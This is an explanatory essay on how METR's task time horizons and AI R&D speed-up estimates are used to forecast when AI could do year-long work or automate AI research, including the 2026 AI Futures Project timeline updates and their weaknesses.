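Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item model from educational testing, but it measures difficulty by the logarithm of the time a person takes to do the task. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from one hour to two. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%, so METR can read the time horizon off the curve.

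For example, an agent with a time horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.86 will complete 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. METR found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is typically four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed half the time.

METR announced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. METR cautioned in the announcement that AI could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that the link between the gains and real-world effects was unclear.

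By January 2026, METR had relatively few tasks left that the newest models failed (METR, 2026). Its set contained 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, according to Cotra.

The November update from Kinniment and colleagues therefore added much longer tasks. Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. Early in 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* had already found a similar doubling time of 3.5 months among recent models, but cautioned that the tasks covered only coding, which AI companies concentrate on.

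### From a work week to a work year

A work year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a 40-hour week, so AI would need about 5.6 more doublings (log₂ 50) to get from week-long tasks to year-long ones. The table shows how long that would take at the latest doubling rate and at the original one.

| Target | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
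| Work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |

Counting from November 2026, AI would reach the work month in mid-2027 at the faster rate. METR originally extrapolated that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031. AI would reach the work year around July 2028 at the faster rate and in early 2030 at the slower one.

These dates are for a 50% success rate. If the 80% time horizon is five times shorter, it will reach a work year 2.3 doublings later, or about eight months at the faster rate.

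### If people's times are wrong

Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as Faisal notes. If METR has overestimated every task's length by the same factor, the dates will shift but the doubling time will stay the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the forecast more, because it would also change the doubling time. Suppose the estimates are right for ten-hour tasks, but tasks rated at 40 hours really take 20. Then the apparent two doublings from 10 hours to 40 are only one, the true doubling time is 7.2 months, and AI has reached only 20 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours would take 6.6 more doublings, or four years instead of 20 months.

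How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR gave contractors some tasks from its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer a 40-hour week would take an experienced colleague between two and eight hours. Matching a year of the colleague's work, rather than the newcomer's, would require another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which adds 8 to 15 months at the latest rate.

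### If the tasks are unrepresentative

In 2025, METR checked whether its trend held for messier work. It rated most of its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This supports the level claim and counts against the rate claim. However, even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

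The data on real work at OpenAI and Google are less encouraging. According to Faisal, AI completed 80% of tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. For comparison, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons of about nine and six hours, respectively.

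Going from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours takes almost 13 doublings. Even at 3.6 months per doubling, that would take nearly four years, and OpenAI's internal figure has been growing more slowly than that rate.

Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If 10% were impossible, AI would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which would make its time horizon look shorter. Another is that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead of the other two companies.

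Cotra suggests that measured time horizons could also understate what AI can do. Few tasks are a year long in the sense that fixing one bug is an hour long. Most large software projects are collections of shorter jobs that a team can divide up, so AI agents that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might be able to complete much larger projects together. Cotra does not expect this to work fully, because dividing up a six-month project so precisely might take two months. But if it works for many projects, AI could do a year's work before its measured time horizon reaches a year.

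### Adding time for what a benchmark leaves out

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, tried to account for the difference between a test and a job. In one of the methods it used for that scenario, called "benchmarks and gaps," the forecasters first estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take eight hours. They then listed what a system with a top score might still be unable to do, such as handle much longer projects or work without frequent feedback. They estimated how long AI developers would need to close each gap and added the times together.

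Suppose AI saturates the benchmark in January 2027. If it then takes 12 months for AI to handle longer projects, 6 to work without feedback, and 6 to become cheap and fast enough, and the forecasters add 6 more for gaps they have not thought of, AI will be able to do the job in July 2029.

The method incorporates the critics' point that a perfect score is not enough, and it gives each gap its own time estimate, which makes the disagreement easier to discuss. But the benchmark provides little evidence about those estimates. If every gap in the example takes twice as long as estimated, the date moves to January 2032. Adding the estimates together could also produce too late a date, since developers may close some gaps before the benchmark saturates.

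The group's later model used METR's time horizon to predict when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group also had to judge how long a time horizon would be enough. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon he required, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated at the time that the time horizon was doubling every four months, so this change alone brings the predicted date forward by about six months.

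By August the group had lost confidence in this approach. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described its "huge weaknesses", including the possibility that no finite time horizon corresponds to automating the job. They preferred uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. Their method estimates how quickly uplift minus one doubles. If it doubles every six months, an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months.

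### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, estimates how much faster AI progress at the company had become. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks interviewing some 15 people at Anthropic and examining internal data on benchmarks, computation, hiring and AI use.

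METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to a Chinese news article, Ifeng's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the index had been rising by about 15 points a year and has risen by about 29 a year since October 2025. METR estimated the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, and it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

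METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but called that figure very uncertain.

A doubling in the rate of AI progress implies that AI speeds up researchers by more than a factor of two, because progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better methods (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If methods supplied half of the earlier progress and computation keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If methods supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

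Better methods require both researchers' work and computation for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, output grows with the square root of each, so tripling output without extra computation takes nine times as much work, and doubling it takes four times as much. Since new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra suggests that researchers may need to work about ten times faster. Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, though METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

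### The AI Futures forecast of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call METR's report the most important reason. They calculate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its previous rate. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

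The forecasters predict when a company would rather have AIs do all its research than have the world's best human team working without AI. All of them now expect this to happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The table shows when AI will replace the best researchers according to each of their main methods.

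| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

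Most of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their similar dates are not the strong evidence that independent methods would provide. The February date is also weak because it comes from runs that were unlikely under the group's model. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model was wrong but have not settled on a reason.

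The forecast is also sensitive to METR's guesses. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24. That would be within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Whether measured speed-up escapes the benchmark problem

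Measuring how much AI speeds up research has a clear advantage over a benchmark because researchers use AI on whatever their work requires, including vague requests and problems that no test designer would choose. If AI makes a laboratory much more productive, it must be useful for real work, whatever its test scores are.

But METR's public estimate measures how fast scores rise on a set of benchmarks, and doesn't directly measure Anthropic's productivity. Most of these benchmarks have clear goals and answers that can be checked, and they are increasingly saturated. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says the link to broader ability is uncertain. Anthropic could be getting faster at producing models that do well on such tasks without getting faster at producing models with good judgement. Epoch AI found a similar limit when it studied whether AI progress had accelerated.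 The three measures that showed acceleration mostly concerned programming and mathematics.

"Twice as fast" is also hard to define. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units like degrees Celsius. If a point near the top of the index represents half as much improvement as a point lower down, a rise from 15 points a year to 29 means the rate of improvement has stayed about the same. METR's own result varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions, including how difficult the test questions were.

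The ratio also depends on which models are included, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included those of all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could support the view that the pace has not changed apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased internal models are included.

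Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case. Anthropic removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" in order to protect information that could help competitors. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The removed evidence may well be stronger than the index, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about it.

More direct measures of productivity also have problems. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using that figure, several economic models all implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. This estimate assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Asking staff about their productivity is no more reliable. In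 its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR explained in February that controlled trials have also become harder, because developers now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task difficult to measure.

Even an accurate measure of today's speed-up would not show how long it will last. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously thought. He argues that a doubling of speed from more AI labour rules out the view that a shortage of computation for experiments would prevent any large speed-up. But that shortage could still slow progress later, and some new methods may work only in larger models, which take more computation to train.
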